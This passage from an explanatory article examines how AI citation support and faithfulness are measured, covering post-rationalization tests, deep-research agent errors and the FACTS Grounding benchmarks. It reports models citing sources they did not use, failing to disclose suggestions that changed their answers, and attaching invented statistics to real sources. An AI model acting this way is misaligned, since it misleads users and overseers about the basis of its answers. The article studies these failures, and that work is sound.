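In one example, the answer gives Germany's unemployment rate in 2020 as 4.31% but the cited page gives 3.81%, which counts as contradictory. In another, the answer gives a petrol price for California but the excerpt shown from the cited page gives only a national average, which counts as extrapolatory. The distinction helps a developer, because the first system misreported its source and the second needed a better source. Later studies classify failures differently. *Attribute or Abstain* (2024) merges the two into "not attributable", while *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* (2024) splits failures into insufficient, contradictory and irrelevant.

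Contradictions were also the hardest label for judge models. On 242 examples from Microsoft's New Bing search engine, GPT-4's F1 score was 87.3 for attributable answers and 89.6 for extrapolatory ones, but 45.0 for contradictory ones. In one error, GPT-4 accepted an average salary of $131,930 as "very close" to the $132,147 on the cited page, while the annotators labelled the answer contradictory. A reader who wanted only a rough figure might agree with GPT-4.

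AttrScore evaluates each reference separately, so it fails sentences that need two passages. The table compares all five definitions on two sentences from the Curie answer, this time citing P2 for the second:

| Definition | "Nine years after", needs P1 and P2 | "1912", cites P2 |
|---|---|---|
| Liu, Zhang and Liang | Passes | Passes |
| ALCE | Passes | Passes |
| GopherCite | Fails, since it allows one quotation | Fails if the rater knows the real year |
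| Attributed QA | Fails, since it allows one paragraph | Passes |
| AttrScore | Extrapolatory, twice | Attributable |

### Which sentences need a citation

Liu, Zhang and Liang require a citation for every statement about the external world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because a generated statement may be wrong however obvious it sounds, and readers differ in what they find obvious. They exempt only questions to the user and statements about the system itself, such as "As a language model, I do not have the ability to ban books." ALCE has no exemptions, so "I'm happy to help" would lower a system's recall, although such sentences were rare in its tests.

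Exempting common knowledge would be closer to how people write, but someone would have to decide what is common. If an evaluator decides that everyone knows where Curie was born, the recall of the four-sentence answer rises from 2/4 to 2/3, though the answer hasn't changed. Some newer evaluations leave this decision to a judge model, which first removes the sentences it classifies as needing no citation. The strict rule is safer for comparing systems because it leaves less to the judge.

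The strict rule penalizes some true statements because no short passage supports them. Menick and colleagues give the example "No US President was ever an AI researcher," which a system could support only by citing the occupations of every president. Systems optimized for citation recall will tend to avoid such statements.

Evaluators also have to decide which sentences a citation covers. Writers often put one citation at the end of a paragraph to cover all of it. Liu, Zhang and Liang count a citation only for the sentence that contains it, so the earlier sentences would fail. A judge model that matches citations to sentences by meaning might pass them.

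### Whether a poor source is enough

A poor source can satisfy almost all of these definitions, as P2 does despite its wrong year. Liu, Zhang and Liang accept this because they aim to let readers check a statement and draw their own conclusions, not to establish that it is true.

False answers passed even with GopherCite's instruction to reject known falsehoods. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the model answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan, and raters marked the answer as plausible and supported. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out false answers, 59.3% of GopherCite's answers were plausible and supported, but only 22.2% were truthful and informative.

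Menick and colleagues trace part of the problem to the citation requirement. A system that must always cite can favor a false sentence over a true one when only the false one has a passage to quote. For example, it can quote Red Bull's slogan to support the claim that the drink makes wings grow, but it has nothing to quote for the true answer if no page states that the drink cannot do this.

A respectable source can also mislead, for example when a system cites a study accurately but omits several others that failed to replicate it. Menick and colleagues doubt that a list of approved sources would help much, because even Wikipedia contains errors and no list would cover every claim a user might ask about.

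*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, distinguishes three questions: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation and intended action. Citation recall tests the second. The third depends on details such as a medical study's date, design and patients. Magesh and colleagues include such a requirement in their legal definition, which works because law has agreed rules about authority. General search has no such rules, so a separate score for source quality is more useful there.

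### The 2023 results

Liu, Zhang and Liang put 1,450 queries to each of four search engines in February and March 2023. Annotators rated from 1 to 5 how helpful the answers seemed.

| Search engine | Citation recall | Citation precision | Perceived usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| perplexity.ai | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |

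On average, the engines' citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences (citation recall), and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence (citation precision). Bing Chat ranked first on precision but third on recall.

The study also reports a correlation of −0.96 between precision and perceived usefulness, and suggests that engines that copy from their sources cite accurately but answer less well. For example, when asked about the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied sentences about biological evolution. The explanation is reasonable, but the correlation was calculated from only the four pairs of averages in the table, and the usefulness ratings differ by only 0.28 points.

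In ALCE, a version of ChatGPT that is now long out of date reached a citation recall of 73.6% on factual questions with several possible readings and 51.1% on questions that needed longer explanations. When it answered the factual questions from memory and a program then looked for a matching passage to cite, recall dropped to 26.7%. The correctness of its answers fell only from 40.4% to 38.3%, so the loss was mainly in the citations.

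### Medical answers and research agents

In *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), Wu, Wu and colleagues introduced SourceCheckup, a program that generates medical questions, collects answers from language models and checks each statement against the sources cited for it. They applied it to five models and 1,200 questions, producing more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. The judge model, GPT-4, agreed with a panel of doctors 88% of the time.

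The journal version, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (2025), concludes that models are still significantly limited in producing trustworthy medical references. The main lesson, as *When fluency outpaces provenance* summarizes it, is that working links did not guarantee that the sources fully supported an answer, even when the model could retrieve documents.

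Newer systems are harder to evaluate because several agents handle the text before the user sees it. In a typical "deep research" system, searcher agents condense web pages, researcher agents write notes with citations, and an orchestrator turns the notes into a report. A claim can lose its citation at any of these steps. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues developed a method to find the step responsible (*Who is the Agent to Blame?*, August 2026).

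Their method compares each sentence that an agent writes with the material that the agent received, instead of with the original web pages. A judge model, GPT-5 mini, looks for supporting passages in that material and assigns one of four errors:

1. **Hallucination:** the material does not fully support the sentence.
2. **Uncited input reliance:** the material supports the sentence, but only with the help of passages that had no citation.
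3. **Uncited output:** cited material supports the sentence, but the agent gave the sentence no citation.
4. **Insufficient citations:** the sentence has citations, but they leave out a source that it needs.

If an orchestrator received the 1912 date in a note citing P2 but cited P1 for the sentence, it would make the fourth error. The method traces a faulty sentence in a final report by starting with the agent that wrote the report. If that agent made no error, the method moves back to the agent that supplied the supporting passage, and so on.

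Hirsch and colleagues applied this to the three top open-source systems on a public leaderboard, using 20 research questions:

| System | Citation recall | Errors traced to the orchestrator | Hallucinations among all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 84.7% | About 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% | About 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | 95% |

In AI-Q and MS-Agent, most errors were citation mistakes in sentences that the agent's own material supported. Some of MS-Agent's reports, for instance, cited the internal numbers of an agent's notes instead of web pages. A test of faithfulness alone would miss these errors. TrajectoryKit runs on a much smaller model, and its orchestrator often attached an invented statistic to a real source. Hirsch and colleagues suspect that the strength of the model matters more than how the agents are arranged, but they did not test different models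 in the same system.

The method partly explains why so many errors are attributed to the orchestrator. The search starts at the end of the chain and stops at the first error, so if a researcher agent invents a claim and the orchestrator then drops its citation, only the orchestrator's error is counted. When Hirsch and colleagues sampled each AI-Q agent's work separately, they found errors in 70.8% of the researchers' sentences and 30.9% of the orchestrator's. The judge model also makes mistakes. Its labels matched human labels on 76% of 50 AI-Q sentences (kappa 0.62).

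These recall figures are not comparable with those from 2023. Research reports are longer and harder to write than search answers, and here a judge model identified the sentences that needed a citation and matched citations to them.

Hirsch and colleagues also tested two fixes on AI-Q, using 50 questions. The first replaced the researchers' notes with excerpts from the web pages they cited, because excerpts had errors only 3.8% of the time. Citation recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7% and precision from 87.6% to 94.1%. The second added a sentence to the orchestrator's instructions telling it not to use information without a citation, which raised recall to 69.6% and precision to 91.0%. The quality of the reports stayed about the same. The standard errors of the recall figures are between 3.2 and 4.1 points, so the gains of about five points are promising but not firmly established.

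## Whether the model used the source it cites

Suppose a system answers "Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903" and cites P1, the passage that records this prize. P1 supports the sentence, so the citation counts towards both citation recall and citation precision. But many web pages give the same date, so the model may have produced it from memory and then attached a passage that happened to agree. The finished text would look the same either way, so P1's support for the sentence does not show that the model used P1 to write it.

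### Corroborative and contributive attribution

Worledge and colleagues define the two relations formally. Let z be a piece of a model's output, along with the question it answers, and let s be a possible source. A corroborative evaluator v(z, s) is 1 if s corroborates z and 0 otherwise. "Corroborates" can mean that s contains z word for word, that z paraphrases something in s, or that s entails z. The definition does not depend on the model, so the same sources would corroborate the same sentence if another model wrote it.

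A contributive evaluator is specific to a model M. It scores how important a source s is to M's output, from 0 to 1, by comparison with a copy of M trained on the same data without s. In one example, a model gives the moon's diameter as "3,475 kilometers". If the copy answers "At least 3,000 kilometers", s contributed to the content, because the new answer does not entail the old one. If the copy answers "3,475,000 meters", s did not contribute to the content, because the new answer gives the same distance in a different unit.

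A source can meet one definition without the other. For example, a page published after training ended can corroborate an answer without having contributed to it. In the other direction, Worledge and colleagues note that methods for tracing influence sometimes flag training documents whose content is irrelevant to the output.

A retrieved passage reaches the model through its prompt, so the obvious way to check whether the model used it is to compare the model's answers to the same question with and without the passage. This takes one more run, whereas testing the effect of a training document directly requires retraining the model.

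### "Faithful" in research on explanations

Researchers who study reliance often call it "faithfulness", a usage that comes from research on explaining models' decisions. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithful explanations, which accurately reflect how the model reached its decision, from plausible ones, which people find convincing.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They also warn against treating users' improved performance as evidence that an explanation is faithful. They imagine a tool that highlights the input words that supposedly determined a model's answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do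 better with this tool because sensible-looking highlights would show them which answers to trust, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model decided.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) applies this sense of faithfulness to citations. It draws on a survey by Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, who treat faithfulness as a causal matter, since a model may encode information without using it in a particular prediction.

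*The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) distinguishes "explanatory" faithfulness, in which the explanation reflects the decision process, from "causal" faithfulness, in which the decision also depends on the explanation. Causal faithfulness is possible only if the model writes the explanation first, as in step-by-step reasoning. A citation marker is also a kind of explanation, but it usually follows its statement, so it can at most be faithful in the explanatory sense.

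### Three conditions for a faithful citation

Under the definition that Wallat and colleagues propose, a statement s with a citation to a document a is faithfully cited if:

1. a is one of the documents retrieved for the model.
2. a supports s.
3. a had a causal effect on s.

This is stricter than requiring reliance alone. If a model misreads P1 and writes that Curie won the Chemistry prize in 1903, the citation fails the second condition even though P1 influenced the sentence.

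In their main example, a user asks for the capital of Germany. Document 1 contains the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin", and document 2 praises Berlin's nightlife. The model answers "Berlin". If it took the answer from document 1 and cites that document, the citation is faithful. If it produced the answer from memory and then found the same answer in document 1, the same citation is correct but unfaithful. If it produced the answer from memory and cites document 2 because the word "Berlin" occurs there, the citation is both incorrect and unfaithful.

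Wallat and colleagues use the term "post-rationalization" for citing sources after the fact. Systems that write an answer first and then search for sources do this by design. Systems that retrieve first and write their own citations may also do it, but readers cannot tell from the answer alone whether they did.

### The planted phrases

Wallat and colleagues tested whether Command R+ used the sources it cited. Command R+ is a 2024 model from Cohere with 104 billion parameters, trained specifically to answer from retrieved documents. They gave it 1,444 real search questions, each with the five best-matching Wikipedia passages. The model first predicted which passages were relevant and which it should cite, then wrote an answer without citations, and finally wrote a version with citations.

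The researchers took cited statements from these answers, typically two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin". They appended each one to another document, where it had no factual context, and ran the question again. The new answer contained the same statement in 63% to 70% of cases, and in those cases they could check whether the model now cited the altered document for it.

| Document that received the phrase | Questions | Altered document cited |
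|---|---|---|
| Random document, added to the prompt | 1,344 | 12% |
| Judged relevant by the model but not cited | 702 | 57% |
| Cited for a different statement | 829 | 55% |

The 12% is 116 of 936 cases, which are apparently the ones where the old statement reappeared.

### What the 57% figure measures

The abstract states that current answers often lack citation faithfulness, "up to 57% of the citations". *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) repeats this figure as a rate for citations in current RAG systems. The 57% is the share of altered documents that the model cited in one of three conditions. The calculation excludes ordinary citations, so the experiment did not measure how often they are unfaithful.

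The figure is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of unfaithful citations. It can be too high. Suppose the model originally cites document 1, and the researchers add the phrase to document 3. If the new answer cites both, the experiment counts a citation to an altered document, although the citation to document 1 may be faithful. The figure can also be too low. A model that answered everything from memory but chose its citations by carefully comparing meanings would rarely cite the altered documents, so it would get a low score despite post-rationalizing every time.

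The reasoning behind the test also fits the 12% better than the 57%. Wallat and colleagues derive the test from the principle that adding irrelevant documents should not change the citations if the answer stays the same. A random document is normally irrelevant. But for the 57%, they added the answer to documents the model had already judged relevant to the question. A page about penguins that ends with the words "Emperor penguin" is poor support for a claim about the largest penguin, but the model could still have drawn on it. They also ran no control to show how often the model would have cited the same documents without the added answer.

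The experiment does show that a few matching words can lead the model to cite a document. This happened in about one case in eight even when the rest of the document was unrelated to the question. Wallat and colleagues call their test preliminary and point out that it assumes the extra text doesn't otherwise change the model's internal processing.

A later study, *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026), reproduced post-rationalization with controls and tested whether reinforcement learning reduces it. The study compared three search agents, which had been rewarded for verifiably correct answers, to the models they were trained from. The difference was not statistically significant in 11 of 12 comparisons. In the other, the trained agent's rate of post-rationalization was 3.0 percentage points higher. This is unsurprising, since the rewards did not depend on whether a citation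 identified the passage the model used to write the sentence.

### How one model decides to cite

Tests of outputs alone cannot show why a model adds a citation. In *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026), van Dort and Heuss examined the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. They ran each question twice, once with a supporting sentence such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and once with an irrelevant sentence of the same form. They instructed the model to add a citation only for information from the document.

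They then used activation patching, which copies internal values from one run into the other at a single location. At the end of the answer, they measured how strongly the model favored opening a citation over ending the sentence. If D is this preference, the effect of a patch is

Score = (D_patched − D_irrelevant) / (D_relevant − D_irrelevant),

where the subscripts name the run. A score of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the behavior seen with the supporting sentence.

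The word "Uganda" in the question was one important location. The question was identical in both runs, but copying the internal values at that word between runs was enough to restore or break the citation behavior. Van Dort and Heuss infer that the model marks whether the country in the question also occurs in the document. They had expected that if citing depended on using the document, the values at the answer would be crucial, but these were not among the most decisive.

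Adjusting the strength of model components also changed the citations directly. Multiplying the output of the relevant components by 1.2 restored over 90% of missing citations and had a negligible effect on the answers. Reducing other components to 60% of their strength removed 9 of 13 unwanted citations. On 6,808 harder questions with several documents, adjusting the same components had much less effect in absolute terms, raising the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents from 0.1% to 2.4%.

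van Dort and Heuss conclude that citing relies heavily on shallow matching of names. The design of the experiment makes this hard to establish. If the irrelevant sentences were about other countries or people, as the description suggests, then the presence of "Uganda" was one of the main differences between the two runs, and even a model that read carefully would respond to it. A sentence about Uganda's currency would have been a better test, because it contains the name but not the answer.

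The study also did not trace how the model produced "Kampala". Even if a crude rule triggered the citation, the model could still have used the cited document.

### Whether models report what influenced them

Another approach is to ask the model what it relied on and then check. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Did the Model Use That?*, mostly with suggestions from a user, such as "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure." The model had to end its answer with a line naming any supplied information the answer depended on, or "none".

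The researchers measured the real influence of a suggestion by asking the same question four more times without it. A suggestion counts as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when the suggestion was present and at most once in the four runs without it. It counts as non-influential if the model gave that answer in at least three of those four runs, or if the model never adopted the suggestion. They left out cases where the count was two.

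They scored models by balanced accuracy, the average of two shares: influential suggestions that the model named and non-influential suggestions that it correctly left out. Guessing scores 0.50. These are some of the results on 1,708 questions:

| Model | Named when influential | Named when non-influential | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
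| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 6% | 1% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 68% | 10% | 0.79 |

None of the eleven frontier models scored above 0.66. Nine of them named at most 31% of the suggestions that had changed their answers. GPT-5 mini named most of the suggestions that had changed its answers, but it named nearly as many that had made no difference.

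The training method, CREDIT, takes a model's own answers, replaces each one's final line with one that matches the measured influence, and trains the model on the result. It needs no human labels. A model trained instead to acknowledge influences in its reasoning did so fairly accurately (0.74), but its final line, the only part users see, stayed at chance level.

Part of CREDIT's improvement is easy to achieve. A rule that names the suggestion whenever the answer agrees with it scores between 0.76 and 0.89, because models rarely give a wrong suggested answer unless the suggestion influenced them. On the harder test, which includes only answers that agree with the suggestion, the three main trained models scored between 0.69 and 0.75, and the frontier models between 0.50 and 0.66.

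Mistakes remain common. When asked which character Patrick Duffy played in "Dallas", with no suggested answer, the trained Qwen3-8B answered "Bobby Ewing" four times. When a user wrongly suggested J.R. Ewing, it gave that answer and reported relying on nothing.

A user's guess also differs from a retrieved document as a source, and Zhou and colleagues did not test the frontier models on retrieved passages. The closest evidence comes from the false science passages in *FaithEval*. Before training, Qwen3-8B often credited these passages even when they had not affected its answer. Training raised its balanced accuracy from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84.

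### Comparing cited evidence with used evidence

In *OmniTrace*, Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared the evidence models cite with the evidence that affects their answers about documents, audio and video. They kept the model's answer fixed, replaced parts of the input with blank text, silence or black frames, and measured how much less probable the answer became. As a control, they replaced the same number of randomly chosen parts.

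OmniTrace uses attention, the weights a model places on its input as it generates each word, to predict which parts of the input matter. It adds up the attention on each passage, image or second of recording, using the last third of the model's layers, and needs no extra runs. On Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the parts it selected had 77% to 96% of the effect of those found by hiding each part in turn, a method that took 16 to 41 extra runs per question.

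When asked for citations, the same model cited a valid source in 82% of its answers about documents, 38% about audio and 31% about video. For audio, hiding the parts that OmniTrace selected reduced the answer's probability 3.1 times as much as hiding the parts the model cited. For documents it was 1.7 times as much, and for video the two reductions were about the same. Of the 120 audio answers that gave a time span, 32 repeated the example span from the instructions, so the model was plainly not reporting which part it had used in those answers.

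The audio that the other two models cited also mattered less than the audio OmniTrace selected, but the passages and video seconds that MiniCPM-o 4.5 cited mattered more than OmniTrace's. How well citations reflect the sources a model used therefore varies with the model and the kind of source.

The study also compared both properties with evidence that people had marked. For documents, the second column shows how much hiding a method's top two passages or images reduced the answer's log-probability per token, beyond the effect of hiding two at random. The third shows how often the method ranked a marked item above an unmarked one, where chance is 0.5:

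| Method | Effect of hiding its choices | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of content | 0.216 | 0.763 |
| Hiding each part in turn | 0.368 | 0.721 |
| ContextCite (hiding random groups) | 0.389 | 0.743 |
| OmniTrace | 0.351 | 0.829 |

Ranking passages by their similarity to the answer found the human-marked evidence better than either hiding method, but the passages it chose had much less effect on the answer. This suggests that the passages a model relies on can differ from those that support the answer. However, the marked evidence is for the correct answer, and this model answered only 23.8% of the document questions fully correctly. Some of the difference may come from wrong answers that relied on the wrong passages.

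### When the model already knows the answer

All of these tests have trouble with overdetermination, where either of two causes would have been enough to produce the same result. Suppose a model remembers that Curie won the Physics prize in 1903, and P1 gives the same date. Removing P1 doesn't change the model's answer, so the removal test classifies P1 as non-influential, even if the model copied the date from it.

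Zhou and colleagues accept this limit, saying that "non-influential" means no measured change in the answer and does not rule out internal reliance. The definition by Wallat and colleagues, by contrast, requires a causal effect but doesn't specify a test for one. They suggest that if someone changes the relevant information in a cited document, the model should either change its statement or reach the same statement another way, for example from memory. The second option is reasonable, but the output then looks the same as if the model had never used the document.

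Changing a value in the source is more informative than removing it. *Cited but Unused* (2026) replaces a value with a false one throughout the retrieved passages, including their titles, and asks the model the question again. The claim counts as coming from the context if the model gives the new value, and from memory if it gives the old one. The paper discards the case as undetermined if the model gives both or neither.

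This works well when the model accepts whatever the passage contains. But a model might normally copy dates from passages and fall back on memory when a date looks wrong. Changing 1903 to 1905 could trigger that fallback, and the test would classify the original claim as remembered although the model had copied it. The possible results for sentence A are:

| What happened in the original run | P1 removed | 1903 changed to 1905 |
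|---|---|---|
| The model copied the date from P1 | 1903 | 1905, or 1903 if it rejects the false date |
| The model remembered the date and then cited P1 | 1903 | 1903, or 1905 if it defers to a conflicting passage |

The editing test shows only which source the model follows when the sources conflict, so it does not prove which one the model used when they agreed.

*The Deterministic Horizon* scores a document d for a claim c as Pr(c | d present) − Pr(c | d removed). Measuring probabilities helps a little, because a document that only reinforces the model's memory can get a positive score even if the answer stays the same. But if the model gives the claim a probability of 0.97 without the document, the score can't exceed 0.03, however much the model uses the document.

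Overdetermination also occurs between documents. Suppose the model does not remember the date, and P1 and P4 both contain it. Removing either passage alone does not change the answer, so neither appears to matter in a test that removes one at a time, although the model needed at least one of them. The test fails because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, tests that erase parts of the input assume that each part contributes independently. *Cited but Unused* avoids this problem by editing every passage at once, but this method cannot show which of the two passages the model used.

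It is easiest to tell whether a model used its source when it could not have learned the answer in training. If a passage contains an invented date, as in "She won the Chemistry prize in 1912", and the system repeats it, the system almost certainly took the date from the passage, because few other sources would contain that mistake. Tests with invented facts therefore measure reliance on the source more cleanly, though a system may behave differently with familiar facts. For familiar facts, reporting what each test measured, such as "the answer changed without the passage", is more accurate than labeling every citation faithful or unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly argue for degrees of faithfulness, because almost no explanation can meet a strict yes-or-no standard.

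### Whether readers need more than support

A reader can open P1 to check whether Curie won the prize in 1903, regardless of how the model came up with the date. A post-rationalized citation is as useful for this check as a faithful one. Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2025), in *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering*, accordingly define attribution as finding the sentences in a given text that fully support a given answer to a question. Their method works after the answer exists and does not depend on how a model produced it. In their user study, people who saw the supporting sentences verified answers faster and more accurately.

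The argument is sound for anyone checking a single claim, but some readers also need to know why the model made the claim. Suppose a manager is responsible for a chatbot that answers questions about leave. The chatbot correctly says that employees get 25 days and cites the current policy, but it took the number from the model's memory, not from the policy. Every citation check passes until the policy changes to 28 days, and then the chatbot may go on answering 25. Only a test of whether the chatbot relies on the policy could have warned the manager in advance.

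Whether the model used the source also matters when the model gives a second opinion. If a doctor suggests a diagnosis and a model agrees, the agreement adds evidence only if the model would have reached the same diagnosis without the suggestion. Zhou and colleagues designed their test around the difference between agreement that depends on the suggestion and agreement that doesn't. Even when the model would have given the same answer on its own, the evidence may be less independent than it looks. If a model learned a fact from Wikipedia in training and also retrieves the Wikipedia page, it has only one source, and detecting this would require contributive attribution to the training data.

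Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the judge takes the explanation as the model's real reasoning, a convincing explanation that misrepresents that reasoning could be the worst possible outcome. A document may support every fact in the explanation even if it played no part in the prediction.

Whether a system relied on a document to reach its answer can also affect how strong the document is as evidence. A system that chooses an answer first and then searches until it finds a page that agrees may find one even if the answer is false, particularly on a disputed subject. The page still supports the claim, but finding it is weak evidence that the claim is true. A reader would need to know what else the search returned to judge the strength of that evidence.

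van Dort and Heuss are most concerned about people who cannot assess the documents themselves and who trust an answer because it has citations. Reliance would not protect them, because a model can use a passage and still misreport it. They would gain more from having someone check that the cited passages support the answer.

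## How definitions shape grounding benchmarks

To check whether sources support thousands of answers, a benchmark's designers need a fixed definition of support and a rule for turning verdicts into a score. Their choices affect which models rank highest. In late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro ranked fourth of 15 models on FACTS Grounding, a benchmark of long answers about documents. On a leaderboard for summaries run by the company Vectara, the same model hallucinated in 13.6% of its summaries and ranked outside the top 25. The prompts in both benchmarks instruct models to use only the source, but the benchmarks differ in their texts, their judges and how they treat inference, refusals and incomplete answers.

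### The task in FACTS Grounding

Google DeepMind (2024) introduced FACTS Grounding to test whether answers are accurate with respect to a document and "sufficiently detailed" to satisfy the user. The benchmark has 1,719 prompts, of which 859 are private so that developers cannot tune their models to them. Each prompt contains an instruction, a document and a request, such as to answer a question or write a summary. The documents average 2,500 tokens (words or parts of words), and the longest have 32,000.

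Every instruction in this benchmark tells the model to rely only on the document, so true additions, whose status is disputed elsewhere, are not allowed here. A model that adds sentence D, "She was born in Warsaw", to a summary of the Curie passage disobeys the user, even if other readers would welcome the addition.

The designers also excluded requests that need expert knowledge, mathematics or complex reasoning. This avoids many of the cases annotators disagree about, such as adding up the running times of three films. An answer can still contain a debatable inference, but the requests seldom require one.

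*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* counts a response as accurate if the prompt supports every claim in it that needs support. Under this conjunctive rule, one unsupported claim makes the whole response inaccurate. The paper calls this kind of accuracy "factuality with respect to given context", but most of the authors discussed so far would call it faithfulness. Claims are checked only against the prompt, so if the prompt gives the wrong year for Curie's Chemistry prize, a response can pass by repeating that year but fails if it gives the correct one.

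The definition refers to the whole prompt, including the user's request. If a user writes that the leave policy gives employees 30 days, but the policy document gives 25, the definition, read literally, allows a response that repeats the user's figure. The judges' instructions are narrower and require comparing the response with the document alone.

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* also states that models should avoid drawing on what they learned in training. The benchmark cannot test this, because it checks whether the documents support a response, not whether the model relied on them to write it. The documents also come from the web, so models may have seen them in training.

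### The check that an answer meets the request

A model could get a perfect faithfulness score by saying almost nothing. If a user provides a company's report and asks for the main reasons revenue fell in the third quarter, the model might reply, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The report supports this sentence, but the sentence doesn't explain why revenue fell. FACTS Grounding disqualifies such responses and counts them as inaccurate.

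Three judge models make this decision. Each one compares the response with a baseline response and looks for minor or major failures to follow the user's instructions. The benchmark disqualifies a response only if all three find a major failure.

This is a weak test of coverage, because the judges are given the request but not the document. The designers tried including the document, but the judges then agreed less with human labels. Without it, a judge can detect that a response is vague or ignores part of the question, but not that it omits a warning given in the document, unless the baseline response mentions that warning.

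The check also lets many poor responses through. On a test set of 450 responses, each judge missed between 63% and 81% of the ineligible ones. This assumes that "positive" in the published figures means ineligible, as the low disqualification rates suggest. Requiring all three judges to agree before disqualifying a response makes the filter even more lenient.

Disqualification lowered the scores of the nine models in the original study by 0.4 to 2.9 percentage points and changed which model ranked first. Gemini 1.5 Flash led Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental by 85.8% to 85.6% before disqualification, but Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental led by 83.6% to 82.9% afterwards. Both gaps are smaller than the margins of error.

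### One benchmark, two sets of instructions

The original judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The final score is the percentage of responses that each judge accepts, averaged across the three. The designers used several judges because models rated their own responses an average of 3.23% higher than those of other models.

The designers tested seven versions of the judges' instructions on 402 human-labelled responses and kept the version that worked best for each judge. Gemini and GPT-4o had to label each sentence as supported, unsupported, contradictory or not in need of support, and could not use world knowledge "unless it is truly trivial". Claude had to label each sentence as accurate or inaccurate. Its shorter instructions contain no rule about world knowledge and no exemption for greetings or opinions.

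The three judges therefore apply slightly different definitions. If a document mentions "President Biden" and a response adds the name "Joe", the verdict from Gemini or GPT-4o depends on whether the name counts as trivial knowledge, while Claude's instructions give no guidance. Choosing instructions by their agreement with people is sensible, but it makes the benchmark's policy on outside knowledge depend partly on the human labellers and partly on each judge.

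The judges' error rates differed more than their instructions did:

| Judge | Ungrounded responses it accepted | Grounded responses it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56% | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 17% |

About one in eight test responses was ungrounded, so the middle column depends on a few dozen cases. Even so, the judges' error rates can explain most of their disagreement. Suppose that 80% of a model's responses are grounded. At these rates, Gemini would accept 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.56, or about 87% of the responses, while Claude would accept about 80% and GPT-4o about 73%. The published scores show a similar spread. For GPT-4o's responses to the public prompts, the three judges gave 86.7%, 79.2% and 71.7%.

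A score of 80% on this benchmark therefore does not mean that 80% of the responses are faithful. Comparisons between models scored by the same judges are more reliable. The designers merged each judge's rankings of the models on the public and private prompts, and the merged ranking matched the ranking by average score.

### The 2025 version and its four kinds of factuality

In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced a larger suite, the FACTS Leaderboard, which includes a revised version of FACTS Grounding. The revision uses the same prompts but replaces the three older judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 and slightly changes the instructions.

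*The FACTS Leaderboard* reports a test of this small change on 320 responses. GPT-5 accepted 93% of the grounded responses with the old instructions and 73% with the new ones. Its acceptances also became more reliable, as the share that people had labelled grounded rose from 83% to 89%. Changing the judge's instructions can therefore lower a model's score even if its answers stay the same.

Published scores for similar models were lower on the revised version of the benchmark. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists 87.8% for a June preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, apparently on the original version. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2% on the revised version. The new judges may not account for the whole difference, since the two models are not identical, but comparing scores across the two benchmark versions would be misleading.

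The suite also contains three other tests. FACTS Parametric tests whether a model can answer short questions from memory, and FACTS Search allows it to use a search engine. FACTS Multimodal consists of questions about images. The headline figure is the plain average of all four:

| Model | Grounding | Parametric | Search | Multimodal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% | 83.8% | 46.1% | 68.8% |
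| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% | 63.9% | 46.9% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% | 77.7% | 44.1% | 61.8% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% | 74.8% | 39.9% | 52.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 30.6% | 73.2% | 39.2% | 51.3% |

Gemini 3 Pro has the highest average, but Gemini 2.5 Pro has the highest Grounding score, which measures faithfulness to documents. OpenAI's o3 has a slightly higher average than Claude 4.5 Opus, although its Grounding score is 26 points lower. The average is a poor guide for choosing a model to summarize contracts, because it also includes credit for recalling facts from memory, which models are instructed not to do in the Grounding tasks.

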